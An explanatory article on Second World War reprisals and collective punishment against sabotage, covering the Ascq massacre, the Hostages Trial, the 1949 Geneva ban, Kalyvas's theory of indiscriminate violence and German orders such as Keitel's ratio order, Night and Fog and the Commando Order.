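# Reprisals and collective punishment as deterrents to sabotage

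## What are reprisals and collective punishment, and were they lawful?

An occupying army depends on railways, power stations and factories that it cannot guard everywhere. When someone damages them and escapes, the army can punish other people, such as residents of the nearest village, relatives of suspects, or prisoners it already holds. Occupiers have long defended this as a way to deter further attacks. Germany did it in much of Europe between 1940 and 1945, and most of the evidence on whether it works comes from those years.

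### The railway line at Ascq

Ascq was a small town of 3,500 people near Lille in northern France, on the main line to Brussels. Late on Saturday 1 April 1944, a local resistance group blew up a set of railway points there. Their target was a goods train, but by chance a train carrying about 400 men of the 12th SS Division "Hitlerjugend" and their light vehicles reached the spot first. Three wagons derailed and the damage was slight, according to the town's own history, Ville de Villeneuve d'Ascq's *Commémoration du Massacre d'Ascq* (2024). Nobody on board was hurt, according to the German broadcaster NDR's *Interview mit NS Verbrecher*.

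The soldiers caught no saboteur that night. Fifteen minutes after the explosion, their commander, Lieutenant Walter Hauck, gathered some of his men, and they went through the streets pulling men out of their houses, a few still in pyjamas, supposedly to repair the track. The soldiers shot them in groups beside the line. German military police eventually arrived from Lille and stopped the killing. By then 86 civilians were dead, the youngest aged 15.

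Blowing up the points was *sabotage*, meaning deliberate damage to railways, power stations, factories or other facilities that an occupier relies on, rather than an attack on its soldiers. The distinction can blur by accident, as it did here when a troop train took a goods train's place. The shooting was a *reprisal*, meaning harm done to people or property in response to an enemy's act, to stop it being repeated. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for a breach of the laws of war that answers an earlier breach by the other side. The shooting was also a *collective punishment*, since it punished a whole town for what a few unidentified people had done. Collective punishment need not involve killing; the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counts harassment and administrative measures against a group.

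A *hostage* is a person whom the occupier holds, or names in advance, to kill or punish if others attack. The men killed at Ascq were not hostages, because nobody had marked them out beforehand. American judges at Nuremberg later used a separate term, "reprisal prisoners", for civilians whom an occupier seizes and kills over something that has already happened. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records the judges' complaint that the wartime evidence used "hostage" for both.

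After the massacre at Ascq in April, the Germans arrested the resistance group itself, with the help of a German counter-intelligence agent. A military court passed death sentences, and a firing squad shot six of the group's members on 7 June 1944. These executions were *selective violence*, which targets individuals for what the occupier believes they have done. The massacre was *indiscriminate violence*, which targets people by group or place, whatever they did. In practice, the difference is often how much the occupier knows. An occupier that cannot tell who carried out or helped an attack has an *identification problem*. Hauck's men had this problem on the night of 1 April and made no effort to solve it.

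### Who ruled and who resisted

By 1942 German forces occupied Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium, northern France, Poland, Serbia, parts of Greece and a vast area of the Soviet Union. Over the next two years they added southern France, much of Italy, Slovakia and Hungary. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe* describes German rule as far harsher in the east than in the west. Military commanders governed Belgium, northern France and Serbia. Civilians appointed by Hitler governed elsewhere: Josef Terboven in Norway, Hans Frank in central Poland, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart in the Netherlands, where most of the Dutch civil service kept working under him, according to Joods Monument's *Civil administration*. The civilian governors had to work alongside the local army commander and the head of the SS and security police, as the Holocaust Education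 & Archive Research Team notes, so several German authorities could be involved in one reprisal. At Ascq, for example, SS troops did the shooting, regular soldiers stationed in the town hid some of the inhabitants and raised the alarm, and the military commander in Lille then forced the newspapers to print a notice blaming the townspeople.

The resisters were just as mixed. Some groups were loyal to governments that had fled abroad, among them Milorg, the main Norwegian military resistance organisation, and Draža Mihailović's Chetniks in Yugoslavia. Communists built their own forces, the best known of which became Tito's Partisans, also in Yugoslavia. Britain sent agents and weapons through the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage in occupied Europe. Soviet partisans fought behind the German front in the east, with varying degrees of direction from Moscow. The group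 at Ascq was made up partly of railwaymen and worked with a regional movement called Voix du Nord. It received its arms by parachute, and two days before the massacre the officer in charge of air drops for the region had shown its members how to use explosives on the track.

### The law in 1940

The rules in force when the war began came mainly from the Regulations attached to the Hague Convention of 1907. These required an occupier to restore public order and safety and to respect "the lives of persons". In the official American text, reproduced by the National Security Archive, Article 50 provides that "No general penalty, pecuniary or otherwise, shall be inflicted upon the population", but the ban covers only penalties for the acts of individuals for which the inhabitants "cannot be regarded as jointly and severally responsible".

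Under that qualification, an occupier could claim that villagers were jointly responsible for sabotage because they had known about it and kept quiet. The article therefore gave little protection. The British army's manual, for example, forbade collective punishment in much the same terms, but then accepted that reprisals against a locality might be necessary when the culprits could not be identified.

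There was no treaty rule on hostages. The United States Army's manual of 1940 permitted an army to hold them as security against unlawful acts by the population, and stated that they "may be punished or put to death if the unlawful acts are nevertheless committed". The Nuremberg judges found that the American, British and French manuals all seemed to permit such reprisals as a last resort, but that only Germany had carried them out, in the Franco-Prussian War and then in both world wars. However, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Foreword To Volume VIII Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) observed that until recently killing hostages had counted as a war crime. A lawyer in 1940 could have argued either side, and lawyers did so after the war in two British trials of German commanders and in one large American trial.

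### The Hostages Trial

The American case was the Hostages Trial of 1947 to 1948, in which a United States military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German generals, chiefly over killings in Yugoslavia and Greece. The judges plainly disliked the law they thought they had to apply. They called the idea of killing one person for another's crime "a barbarous relic of ancient times", and went on to hold that customary law still allowed an occupier to take hostages and, as a last resort, to shoot them. Their conditions were strict:

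- The occupier must first have tried its other means of keeping order, such as identity cards, curfews, restricted zones and the detention of suspects.
- It must have failed to catch the people responsible. If it caught them, it lost any right to kill others in their place.
- The population must have been a party to the offence, actively or passively, and the hostages must have some connection with the crime through that population.
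- The occupier must have published the hostages' names and addresses, with a warning of which acts would lead to their deaths.
- The killing must not exceed in severity the offences it was meant to deter.
- A court martial must have found that all of this was so. For reprisal prisoners the judges allowed one exception, where a delay would defeat the purpose.

These conditions were based partly on deterrence. The judges ruled out shooting people from one community for an attack in another partly because "there would be no deterrent effect upon the community where the offence was committed". The warning followed the same logic, since a threat cannot deter people who have not heard it. The tribunal thought an occupier should consider milder measures before it shot anyone, though these could also fall on people who had done nothing. They included curfews, restrictions on food, levies of money,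 forced labour to repair sabotage and the destruction of property near the scene.

The reprisal at Ascq would have failed this test almost completely. There was no list of names, no court and no serious search for the saboteurs, and 86 people died for a derailment that hurt nobody. At most, a defence lawyer could have pointed out that some of the saboteurs were local.

The judges held that orders fixing a ratio of executions to German dead were unlawful in any circumstances, and called one set of shootings in Serbia, whose victims had no connection to the attack, "plain murder". According to the case report in the Legal Tools database, the tribunal convicted eight of the ten generals who remained on trial to the end on various counts, with sentences from seven years to life, and acquitted the other two.

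### The ban of 1949

Eighteen months after the judgment, governments removed the permission that the judges had found in customary law. The earlier Geneva Conventions had protected only combatants, as the introductory note in lagen.nu's *Geneva Convention (IV) on Civilians, 1949* explains. The Fourth Geneva Convention, of 12 August 1949, protects civilians, including those under foreign occupation. In the United Nations' text, Article 33 prohibits punishing a protected person for an offence that he or she "has not personally committed". It also prohibits collective penalties, "all measures of intimidation or of terrorism", and reprisals against protected persons and their property. Article 34 prohibits taking hostages, and Article 28 prohibits an occupier from using the presence of civilians to make a place immune from attack.

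The law no longer includes the qualification about joint responsibility or an exception for measures of last resort. Serralvo (2022), in *Concomitant Prohibitions*, argues that the ban on collective punishment is absolute, so an occupier cannot use deterrence as an excuse. The delegates of 1949 adopted the rule even though they accepted that it would seriously restrict an occupier's ability to protect itself against illegal combatants. States keep a limited right to answer another state's wrongdoing with countermeasures, but Rymarczyk (2025) points out that these cannot override the humanitarian rules against reprisals.

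No treaty defines collective punishment, so its limits remain somewhat uncertain. Most lawyers look for a punitive purpose before they apply the term. On Serralvo's reading, an intention to intimidate or pressure a group is enough, even if the occupier has other aims too. A reprisal meant to frighten a village out of helping saboteurs would therefore clearly fall within the ban.

### Legality, purpose and effect

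Arguments about reprisals tend to mix up the question of whether they are lawful or right with two others. International law has prohibited reprisals against civilians under occupation since 1949. The Nuremberg judges thought the older law was more permissive, but they still found the practice morally repugnant.

Another question is whether deterrence was the real purpose. The evidence from the Lille region is mixed. After saboteurs attacked railway lines there in 1942, the German general Niehoff had notices of reprisals put up in the streets, presumably to deter further attacks. The massacre at Ascq looks much more like revenge, and NDR describes the soldiers' mood as vengeful. Hauck did have orders from General Sperrle for dealing with "terrorists": return fire at once, surround the area, check all civilians without distinction, and burn any house from which shots had come. Under these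 orders, the terrorists were to blame if innocent people were hit. But the passages that Ville de Villeneuve d'Ascq quotes contain no instruction to shoot men already under guard. Revenge was no defence even under the law of the time. In Harvard Law School's transcript of the judgment (1948), the judges say that military necessity did not extend to killing innocent inhabitants for revenge.

The definition and legality of reprisals do not settle whether they deter sabotage. A massacre committed in a rage may still terrify the next village, and a carefully announced threat may drive people into the resistance. The Nuremberg judges stated as general truths, without measuring either effect, that shooting hostages could strengthen a law-abiding occupier and that unlawful reprisals could set off "an endless cycle" of retaliation.

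The massacre at Ascq cannot show by itself whether reprisals deterred sabotage. About 20,000 people came to the funeral on 5 April and thousands in the district stopped work, which suggests anger more than submission. But if sabotage on that stretch of line had stopped afterwards, the cause might have been either the massacre or the arrest of the saboteurs. To tell these apart, one would need to know what would have happened that spring without the massacre. Nobody can observe this *counterfactual*, so anyone who claims that reprisals worked or backfired has to estimate it from other places and times.

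## How could punishing bystanders deter a saboteur?

In March 1944 the German authorities in occupied Greece announced that they would respond to sabotage by hanging three residents of the nearest village, unless the culprits were arrested within 48 hours or there was proof that the villagers had actively discouraged sabotage. They told every Greek who heard of a planned attack to warn the nearest military post, as a matter of self-preservation.

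In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) uses this notice to explain the logic of indiscriminate violence. An occupier that cannot identify the saboteur cannot punish him, so it threatens people connected to him in some way and leaves them to deal with him. Even a very strong army can struggle to identify its enemies. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Local people often know who the fighters are but keep quiet out of sympathy or fear, and the threat is meant to give them a stronger reason to talk.

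General Hubert Lanz, a defendant in the Hostages Trial, made a similar threat with hostages already in custody. After repeated sabotage of cables around Arta in western Greece, Lanz ordered the arrest of 40 "distinguished citizens" from two towns. Troops were to shoot ten of them for every further act of cable sabotage, according to the prosecution's argument in the Nuremberg Trials Project's online transcript.

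### Three routes to the saboteur

A threat against bystanders can stop an attack in three ways. In the simplest, the saboteur hears of the threat and holds back out of concern for the people at risk. This should work best on saboteurs who live among the likely victims. A team from 30 kilometres away may know nobody in the village nearest the railway line, and it can choose where to attack and therefore which village to put at risk.

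The neighbours can also inform on the saboteurs or press them to stop. The March 1944 notice seems to have been meant mainly to encourage this, since it offered safety to villagers who discouraged sabotage. But this could work only if the villagers knew about attacks in advance and feared the Germans more than the partisans. A German army order that Kalyvas quotes stated the second condition openly.

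Some evidence for this route comes from Vietnam. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) describes work by Rex Douglass, who argued that a credible threat of random targeting could push civilians into giving information, which the army then used to target individuals. Douglass found that communities that informed more suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence. This fits his argument but does not show that fear made people inform, because an army with informants in a village has less need to shell it, whatever their reasons for informing.

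Finally, resistance leaders may order restraint. They depend on civilians for food, shelter and silence, and they may have longer-term plans that a wave of reprisals would wreck. The Norwegian resistance rejected attacks on the Germans in 1943 partly for such reasons. Greek partisans resisted calls for all-out war in the cities because they expected reprisals to turn the population against them. Such an order can stop people who would willingly have taken the risk, but it does not bind rival groups.

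### Why the threat needs a promise

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration made for this text and does not come from any published study. A saboteur holds back when

pS + wN(q1 − q0) > V

Here V is the value of the attack to the saboteur, and pS is the punishment the saboteur personally expects, allowing for the chance of escape. N is the number of bystanders at risk, and w is the weight the saboteur gives to each of their lives. Each bystander's chance of being killed is q1 if the attack goes ahead and q0 if it does not.

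Suppose V is 20, pS is 5, N is 100, w is 0.5 and q1 is 0.6. If the occupier mostly leaves quiet villages alone, q0 might be 0.1. The attack then adds 0.5 to each person's chance of dying, the left-hand side is 5 + 50 × 0.5 = 30, and the saboteur holds back. Now suppose the occupier also kills many people in places where nobody has attacked anything, so that q0 is 0.4. The attack then adds only 0.2 to each person's chance of dying, the left-hand side falls to 15, and the saboteur attacks.

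The punishment for sabotage is equally severe in both cases, but the villagers now gain less from the saboteur's restraint. With these numbers, deterrence fails once q0 reaches 0.3. The occupier could try to compensate by threatening more people. With 200 at risk and q0 at 0.4, the total is 25 and the saboteur holds back again. But if q0 equals q1, the number of people threatened makes no difference.

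The formula leaves out a lot, including informers, who would raise pS, and orders from above, which would replace the saboteur's own judgement with a commander's. V may also not be fixed. Kalyvas notes that insurgents sometimes ambush soldiers close to a village because the reprisal will bring them recruits, in which case the reprisal adds to the value of the attack.

The gap between q1 and q0 depends on *assurance*, the part of a threat that promises safety to those who comply. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that scholars and governments have paid far too much attention to making threats frightening and too little to this promise. Pauly writes that "pain sheds its coercive power when it cannot be avoided." The book's evidence comes from attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from developing nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, for example, Iraqi leaders concluded that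 sanctions would continue whether or not they admitted inspectors, so they defied the demands.

Some of the reasons Pauly gives for governments to doubt a promise of safety also apply fairly well to villagers. A target may face several coercers, and satisfying one does not stop another from punishing it. A Greek village could face both the Germans and the partisans. In Pauly's account, targets also worry that a concession will reveal something new and invite further demands. A villager who reported a planned attack would reveal some knowledge of the people planning it, which was dangerous to admit to the German police.

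Pauly describes a further difficulty, the "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise of restraint less believable. An occupier that burns a village shows that it is willing to carry out its threat, but may also convince people that it will burn villages whatever they do. The article *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces the credibility of such promises to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. The Germans in Greece had little such reputation by March 1944, since their reprisals the previous December had killed more than 1,300 villagers.

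The promise to spare those who comply need not be completely reliable. Pauly accepts that conceding is always a gamble, and that people will take a bigger risk of being punished anyway if the punishment for defiance is worse. Likewise, in the example above, deterrence still works when the innocent face a one-in-ten chance of death.

### Why indiscriminate violence backfires

Kalyvas's second proposition is that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war. His book gives five reasons, with examples from many wars, including several from the German occupation of Europe.

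People see punishment for something they did not do as deeply unfair, and their anger can make them accept risks they would normally avoid. After the Guatemalan army killed about 50 people in the village of La Estancia, 40 young men and women left to join the guerrillas. But angry people need an organisation to join. Left-wing groups in Argentina provoked the army in the hope of starting a revolution. The army terrorised the population, but it also destroyed the groups, leaving people with no other group to join.

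Indiscriminate violence also weakens the incentive to obey, because it can make obedience nearly as dangerous as resistance. A German report from the occupied Soviet Union described how an ordinary person there might reason: the Bolsheviks would shoot anyone who had stayed with the Germans, and if the Bolsheviks never came back, the Germans would shoot them sooner or later. Joining the partisans looked like the best chance of survival. In the formula, this corresponds to q0 getting close to q1.

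The punishment also tends to fall on the wrong people, even by the occupier's standards. Active resisters expect trouble and hide, while those who have done nothing stay at home. Kalyvas calls this "reverse discrimination". In 1944 a Fascist at Neviano Arduini, in the Italian province of Parma, waited at his door to welcome German soldiers. They asked for his papers, he went in to fetch them, and when he came out they shot him in front of his children.

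This makes the resistance's protection valuable. In occupied Poland, members of the underground often had better identity papers than other people and had answers ready for the usual police questions. If the Germans caught them in a round-up, the organisation might try to get them out or give their families money for bribes. An individual normally does better by staying out of a resistance movement, because members take the risk while everyone shares the benefit. German terror reduced that advantage by making it dangerous to stay out too. A rebel group can also withhold its protection. The Vietcong sent people who had evaded its taxes for "re-education" in hamlets that the government was shelling.

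Lastly, occupiers overestimate the ties between civilians and fighters. In April 1944 the villagers of Malandreni, in southern Greece, learned that Communist-led partisans planned to ambush a German officer who was due to visit. Fearing reprisals, they asked the local party branch to get the ambush cancelled. The village party secretary took the request to his regional superior, who asked whether he was representing the Germans and added that other villages the Germans had burned had joined the partisans. The villagers had responded to the threat as the Germans would have wished, but they had no power over the partisans. Kalyvas did find a few Greek villages that persuaded partisans to spare them.

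These five reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Anger and the need for protection could increase resistance, while weak ties between villagers and partisans would only make a reprisal useless. Kalyvas is also mainly explaining whom civilians support, not how many railway lines get blown up. A small team with explosives from abroad may need few recruits, so a village's anger might add little to its work, and the villagers' pleas may not reach it.

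### When terror works

Kalyvas thinks that indiscriminate violence can sometimes work. In his account, civilians side with whoever can best keep them alive. They tend to support the resistance if it can protect them from an indiscriminate occupier, and otherwise tend to support the occupier, even a brutal one. In the second case, the occupier does not need to find the guilty. Whether indiscriminate violence works therefore depends heavily on the balance of power.

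His clearest example is from northern Greece in October 1941. After a new and very small partisan group killed German soldiers, German troops burned the villages of Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia and shot all 207 of their male inhabitants. Men from surrounding villages then formed militias, with German permission, and set up watch posts to keep the partisans out. Sometimes they caught partisans and handed them over. One man denounced his wife's cousin, whom the Germans hanged. Resistance in the area faded over the winter.

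The neighbours at Kerdilia did what the March 1944 notice would later demand of others. But the partisans were already weak, and winter may have contributed to the lull. Kalyvas contrasts the case with Yugoslavia in 1941 and Greece in 1943 and 1944, where reprisals failed. He argues that by then the partisans could protect civilians and punish collaborators themselves.

Lasting control is the other condition. Informers need protection after the soldiers leave, and reprisal units usually left quickly. In 1971 a pro-Pakistani volunteer in what is now Bangladesh guided an army column to a rebel hideout, then came home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped. In the spring of 1944 a German field commander in Greece reported that reprisals had no noticeable effect because permanent control did not follow them. An occupier with enough troops to stay might get better results, though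 it could also use those troops to guard more of its railways.

Another objection, raised in Brandsch's *Killing Civilians in Civil War* (2020), is that the people an occupier punishes may not be the people it wants to influence. In November 1941 a German company came to Baranivka, a Ukrainian village where partisans had killed two officers and a soldier. The company's commander threatened to shoot people at random unless the villagers named those responsible. They seemed unable to, so he picked ten men, a firing squad shot them, and the soldiers burned most of the houses. Brandsch suggests that the army may have accepted extra hatred in Baranivka to frighten every other village in the area.

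This would work only if people in other villages could see a pattern. Brandsch separates "group-selective" violence, which follows a rule such as punishing villages where attacks occur, from "arbitrary" violence, which follows no rule that people can detect. The problem of muddled incentives applies mainly to the arbitrary kind. This distinction is a fair criticism of theories that treat all collective punishment as random. Baranivka is an awkward example, though, because the villagers apparently had no information to give. People in a neighbouring village could easily have concluded that the Germans would punish them for things they neither knew about nor could prevent.

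### Why occupiers do it anyway

Indiscriminate violence so often backfires that its apparent popularity with armies is puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that it is less common than it looks, because a massacre attracts more attention than a series of individual killings. In the Argolid, the region of Greece that Kalyvas studied most closely, selective violence accounted for almost exactly half of civilian deaths, although historical accounts had given a very different impression.

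Ignorance of the political harm explains less than one might expect about why armies use indiscriminate violence. After one massacre in Greece, Hermann Neubacher, the German envoy for south-eastern Europe, complained to a military commander that its political effect surely outweighed all of Germany's anti-Communist propaganda, but the reprisals continued. Sometimes the cause lies in the army's own institutions. An American adviser in one Vietnamese province said that his side had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer shells at unobserved targets in a month, while the province's budget for gathering intelligence was $300.

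*The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2004) identifies the main reason for indiscriminate violence as the fact that it takes fewer resources than selective violence. Selective violence requires informers, files, interpreters and enough troops to protect the people who talk, whereas one company can burn a village in an afternoon. A German directive instructed commanders in the occupied Soviet Union to keep order through "suitable draconian measures" and not to ask for more men.

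The ease of reprisals can explain why an army starts them, but by Kalyvas's own account it cannot explain why an army continues once the damage is obvious. He predicts that armies will gradually become more selective, and finds some evidence of this in Greece. After the killings of December 1943, new orders required German commanders to look for the actual perpetrators first and allowed only division commanders to decide on reprisals. Troops never fully followed these orders.

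### What would count as proof

German officers thought deterrence was working. General Hellmuth Felmy, who commanded a corps in southern Greece, testified at Nuremberg that his forces had declared the Peloponnese a combat zone when conditions there became unbearable. He said surprise attacks then fell considerably and finally stopped (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for NMT 7*, 1947). A German report from the time also recorded a conspicuous drop in sabotage and raids. Sabotage was certainly common, as Felmy's lawyer counted 157 acts of it in the corps's war diary for the first half of 1944.

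Felmy was on trial and had a motive to say this, but the claim would be weak even from a neutral witness. The declaration came with a plan to cordon off areas, cut the partisans off from civilians and then attack the partisans. Any of these measures could have reduced sabotage without frightening villagers. The partisans may also have moved elsewhere. The same set of German reports describes a growing threat to supply routes in Greece as a whole.

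A more general problem with before-and-after counts is that reprisals follow attacks. A district might have four acts of sabotage in an average month, two in a quiet one and eight in a bad one. A commander who burns a village after every bad month will usually see fewer attacks the next month, even if the burning has no effect.

Comparing districts can produce the opposite mistake. Occupiers burn villages mostly where resistance is strong, so the burned districts will probably have more sabotage afterwards than the untouched ones. Reprisals could then appear to cause resistance even if they had reduced it somewhat.

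Better evidence would come from comparing places with similar levels of sabotage and a similar likelihood of more, where the occupier punished some and spared others for reasons unrelated to the resistance there. Researchers would also need to count attacks in neighbouring districts, in case the saboteurs had moved or the fear had spread. They would have to keep counting long enough to detect a delayed reaction, and count sabotage separately from attacks on soldiers.

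Kalyvas acknowledges that he had no comparable evidence for his second proposition. He calls it "a conjecture" and notes that nobody knows how many attacks or recruits there would have been without indiscriminate violence. His description of Nazi reprisals as an apparently "utter and complete failure" is therefore stronger than his evidence allows. Kerdilia counts against that description, as does the testimony of a Vietcong organiser, which he cites in a footnote, that the movement was strongest in villages the government had not shelled and weakened where shelling was frequent.

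Later researchers have tried to compare cases more carefully. According to Brandsch, many of their studies found that indiscriminate violence harmed the side using it, while fewer, including one by Jason Lyall in 2009, found that it could suppress rebels.

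## What was German reprisal policy in occupied Europe?

German reprisals were based on written orders that Hitler and the High Command of the Armed Forces issued between 1941 and 1944. Local commanders kept considerable discretion, but the orders governed whom they could kill, whether courts had any role, and what the killings were meant to achieve. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the High Command, signed several of them.

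The German army's reprisals had precedents in earlier wars. When civilians took up arms in France in 1870 and 1871, German troops executed hostages, destroyed whole villages and drove out the inhabitants, according to the online history encyclopedia EHNE. They did much the same in the First World War, more because they feared irregular fighters than because they had encountered them. In Ukraine in 1918, however, the Germans stopped relying on deterrence and tried to calm the country by working with local authorities. In Poland in September 1939 the army went back to taking hostages.

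### The Barbarossa decree, May 1941

On 13 May 1941, nearly six weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Keitel signed a decree on Hitler's behalf that ended the military courts' jurisdiction over Soviet civilians. Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression's *Translation of Document 886-PS* (1946) gives as the reason that the territory was vast and the courts were short of staff, so the troops would have to defend themselves "ruthlessly" against hostile civilians.

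The decree ordered soldiers to kill guerrillas in battle or in pursuit. If they caught a civilian suspect later, an officer decided on the spot whether to shoot. The decree prohibited holding suspects for a later trial, so an officer who doubted a suspect's guilt had to choose between shooting and release. If troops came under treacherous attack from a village and could not immediately identify the attackers, they were to use collective force against the village, on the orders of an officer of at least battalion commander's rank.

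The decree also ended the compulsory prosecution of German soldiers for crimes against civilians. Judges were to order prosecution only where discipline or the safety of the troops required it. Villagers who obeyed every German order therefore had little protection against a soldier who shot them anyway, which weakened any assurance of safety the army might have offered in return for obedience.

In July Keitel went further. He declared legal punishment inadequate and ordered troops to use terror. The International Military Tribunal, which tried Keitel and other Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, described this order in its judgment, reproduced by the history website PHDN. Four days after the order, the High Command told its commanders to destroy their copies of the May decree. The decree stayed in force, but Soviet villagers could learn the rules only by watching what the soldiers did.

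### Fifty to a hundred for one

Resistance grew in much of occupied Europe after the invasion of the Soviet Union, and on 16 September 1941 Keitel sent commanders a general order about it. The English text is in Nuremberg Trials Project's *Communist Insurrection in occupied territories* (1941). Keitel wrote that the measures taken so far had proved inadequate and that Hitler now wanted "the most drastic means" everywhere. The main instructions were these:

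- Commanders should assume that every act of resistance was Communist in origin, whatever the circumstances.
- They should generally treat the execution of 50 to 100 Communists as suitable "atonement" for the life of one German soldier.
- The manner of execution should add to the deterrent effect.
- Where a court martial did try someone, the penalty for sabotage or espionage should as a matter of principle be death.

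The stated purpose was deterrence. Keitel argued that human life often counted for nothing in unsettled countries, so only unusual severity would work. The 40 copies went to commands across Europe, including those in Norway, the Netherlands, France, Belgium, Poland, Serbia, Greece and Ukraine. Commanders had to pass the principles on to their subordinates. Keitel set no minimum rank for ordering the executions.

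Keitel's ratio applied only to dead soldiers. For sabotage, such as blowing up a bridge or cutting a cable, his order specified only the death of the saboteur. On paper, a saboteur who avoided killing Germans therefore put fewer other people at risk. But commanders also had instructions to act drastically at the first sign of trouble, and they could set their own quotas for sabotage, as General Lanz later did around Arta with ten hostages for each cut cable.

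Keitel's order gave people little assurance that they would be spared if they did not resist. He told commanders not to rely on mild penalties backed by the threat of harsher ones, and the assumption that all resistance was Communist reduced that assurance further. If nationalists killed a German, Communists would be killed in reprisal. Communists therefore gained little by not resisting, and nationalists who attacked Germans endangered their political rivals rather than their own neighbours.

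Keitel anticipated that the shootings might cause anger. His order called for propaganda telling people that the army was ridding them of Communist criminals, and recommended paying the population to cooperate. It ruled out further support for locally raised forces, on the grounds that they endangered German troops. By the last months of the occupation in the east, however, the Germans were arming collaborators in fortified villages.

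Commanders applied the ratio most literally in Serbia, during the massacres at Kraljevo and Kragujevac in October 1941. Elsewhere the ratio varied. In Italy in 1944 the Germans generally used a ratio of ten Italians for each German killed, and after a partisan bombing in Rome they shot 335 people in the Ardeatine caves. The Nuremberg trial index at Harvard Law School lists the execution of 100 Poles for every German killed.

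### Night and Fog

Hitler worried that public executions could make martyrs. In 1941 a German military court sentenced a Frenchwoman to death for helping several people escape to the unoccupied part of France. Hitler commuted the sentence, but ordered that she disappear secretly into a German prison, cut off from the outside world. Gruchmann (1981), in *„Nacht- und Nebel"-Justiz*, traces the Night and Fog decree of 7 December 1941 to this case. Hitler had come to think that a death sentence did not deter if it came long after the offence, and that a prison sentence did not deter because everyone expected an amnesty when the war ended.

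Keitel at first objected that the Germans could not sentence every resister to death and that military courts would refuse to cooperate, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Night and Fog Decree*. But the covering letter in Keitel, Himmler and Scharfe's *Regulations for the Night and Fog program* (1942) sets out Hitler's theory without reservations. Hitler held that even hard labour for life would look like weakness, and that "efficient and enduring intimidation" required either execution or measures that kept the prisoner's relatives and the wider population from knowing what had happened.

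The decree covered sabotage, espionage, attacks on people, Communist conspiracy, help to the enemy and illegal possession of weapons. A military court in the occupied country could try a case only if a death sentence was likely and the execution could follow within about a week of arrest. Otherwise the secret field police took the suspect to Germany, and nobody at home received any news. The local court authority made the first decision together with the Abwehr, the military counter-intelligence service, and the senior commander in the territory had the final say. The decree applied in Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, and did not change the harsher rules in the east.

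This was selective violence because the Germans took people they suspected, but much of the punishment still fell on others. The Nuremberg tribunal, in the passage Mazal Library reproduces, found that the secrecy was meant to create anxiety in the prisoners' families. The museum describes the decree as a replacement for taking hostages, but threats against bystanders continued in the west, as General Niehoff's notices around Lille in 1942 showed.

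Secrecy also created a problem for the theory. Prisoners who came home would reveal what had happened to them, so none could be allowed to return. Roland Freisler, a senior official at the Justice Ministry, drafted rules to stop the courts from unexpectedly freeing anyone. Prisoners whom the courts acquitted went to the Gestapo and into "protective custody", so being innocent helped a suspect very little after arrest.

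The German bureaucracy had difficulty making prisoners disappear without a trace. When a Belgian prisoner died in Bochum in October 1942, the prison prepared a letter asking his widow whether she would pay for the burial. A prosecutor stopped the letter before it was sent, but could not stop the prison from registering the death as usual.

Gruchmann estimates that the army handed about 7,000 people to the ordinary German courts under the decree. By the end of April 1944, those courts had judged 1,793 of them and imposed an estimated 340 death sentences. These figures exclude people the Gestapo deported on its own authority, as it increasingly did from 1943.

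In June 1943 Werner Hülle, a lawyer in the High Command, wrote to the Justice Ministry that the trials did not deter the occupied populations, who never heard whether a prisoner had gone to the guillotine or to a concentration camp. He was proposing to save work by dropping the trials and leaving the prisoners with the Gestapo. Secret verdicts could hardly frighten anyone, and the letter does not show whether the disappearances did.

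### The Commando Order

Hitler's Commando Order of 18 October 1942 threatened the raiders themselves. Its text, *Order to military headquarters and the SS* (1942), required German troops to kill all enemies on commando missions in Europe or Africa "to the last man", whether or not they wore uniform, carried weapons or tried to surrender. If the police caught individual agents or saboteurs and passed them to the army, the army had to hand them over at once to the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, and could not hold them in a prisoner-of-war camp even briefly. The order exempted soldiers captured in ordinary battles and large landings. Hitler threatened to hold officers responsible under military law if they failed to carry it out.

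The order presented the killings as retaliation for British instructions to kill German prisoners. Hitler explained his reasons more fully to commanders in a secret supplement, which Alfred Jodl, the High Command's chief of operations, circulated the next day (Hitler and Jodl, *Orders to commanding officers that all captured commandos are to be exterminated*, 1942). Hitler's main concern was the damage a small team could do. He argued that the loss of a single power station could deprive the Luftwaffe of many thousands of tons of aluminium, and so of "countless aircraft". He also thought that Britain and America would always find volunteers, because raiders ran hardly any risk if they could blow up their target, surrender and claim the protection of the Geneva Convention. He concluded that the enemy had to learn that saboteurs had no chance of survival.

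This is a more coherent theory of deterrence than the one in Keitel's order of September 1941. It relies on raising the punishment the saboteur personally expects (pS in the previous section's formula) and does not depend on anyone's concern for bystanders. Hitler also saw that the enemy had to hear about the policy. The armed forces had announced it in their public report of 7 October, and further reports were to mention briefly each time troops wiped out a sabotage unit.

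The order's weakness is that raiders who expect to die if they surrender have every reason to fight on. The threat is also unlikely to deter men who have already accepted that they will probably be killed. The order stayed in force until the end of the war, although after the Normandy landings the Germans exempted commandos captured in the immediate battle area, according to the Nuremberg judgment at PHDN.

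### The end of the courts in the west

In the summer of 1944 the Germans largely removed the courts from the fight against resistance in western Europe, as they had done in the Soviet Union three years earlier. Hitler issued the "Terror and Sabotage" decree on 30 July, five days after the Americans broke through near Avranches in Normandy. It ordered troops to overpower violent resisters caught in the act on the spot. Anyone caught later was to go to the Security Police and SD.

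The change was meant to suppress the growing resistance in the territories Germany still held. Not all Germans thought it was necessary. As late as 30 June, the chief military judge for Belgium and northern France had said that the invasion had not made the situation much more tense and that harsher sentences were unnecessary.

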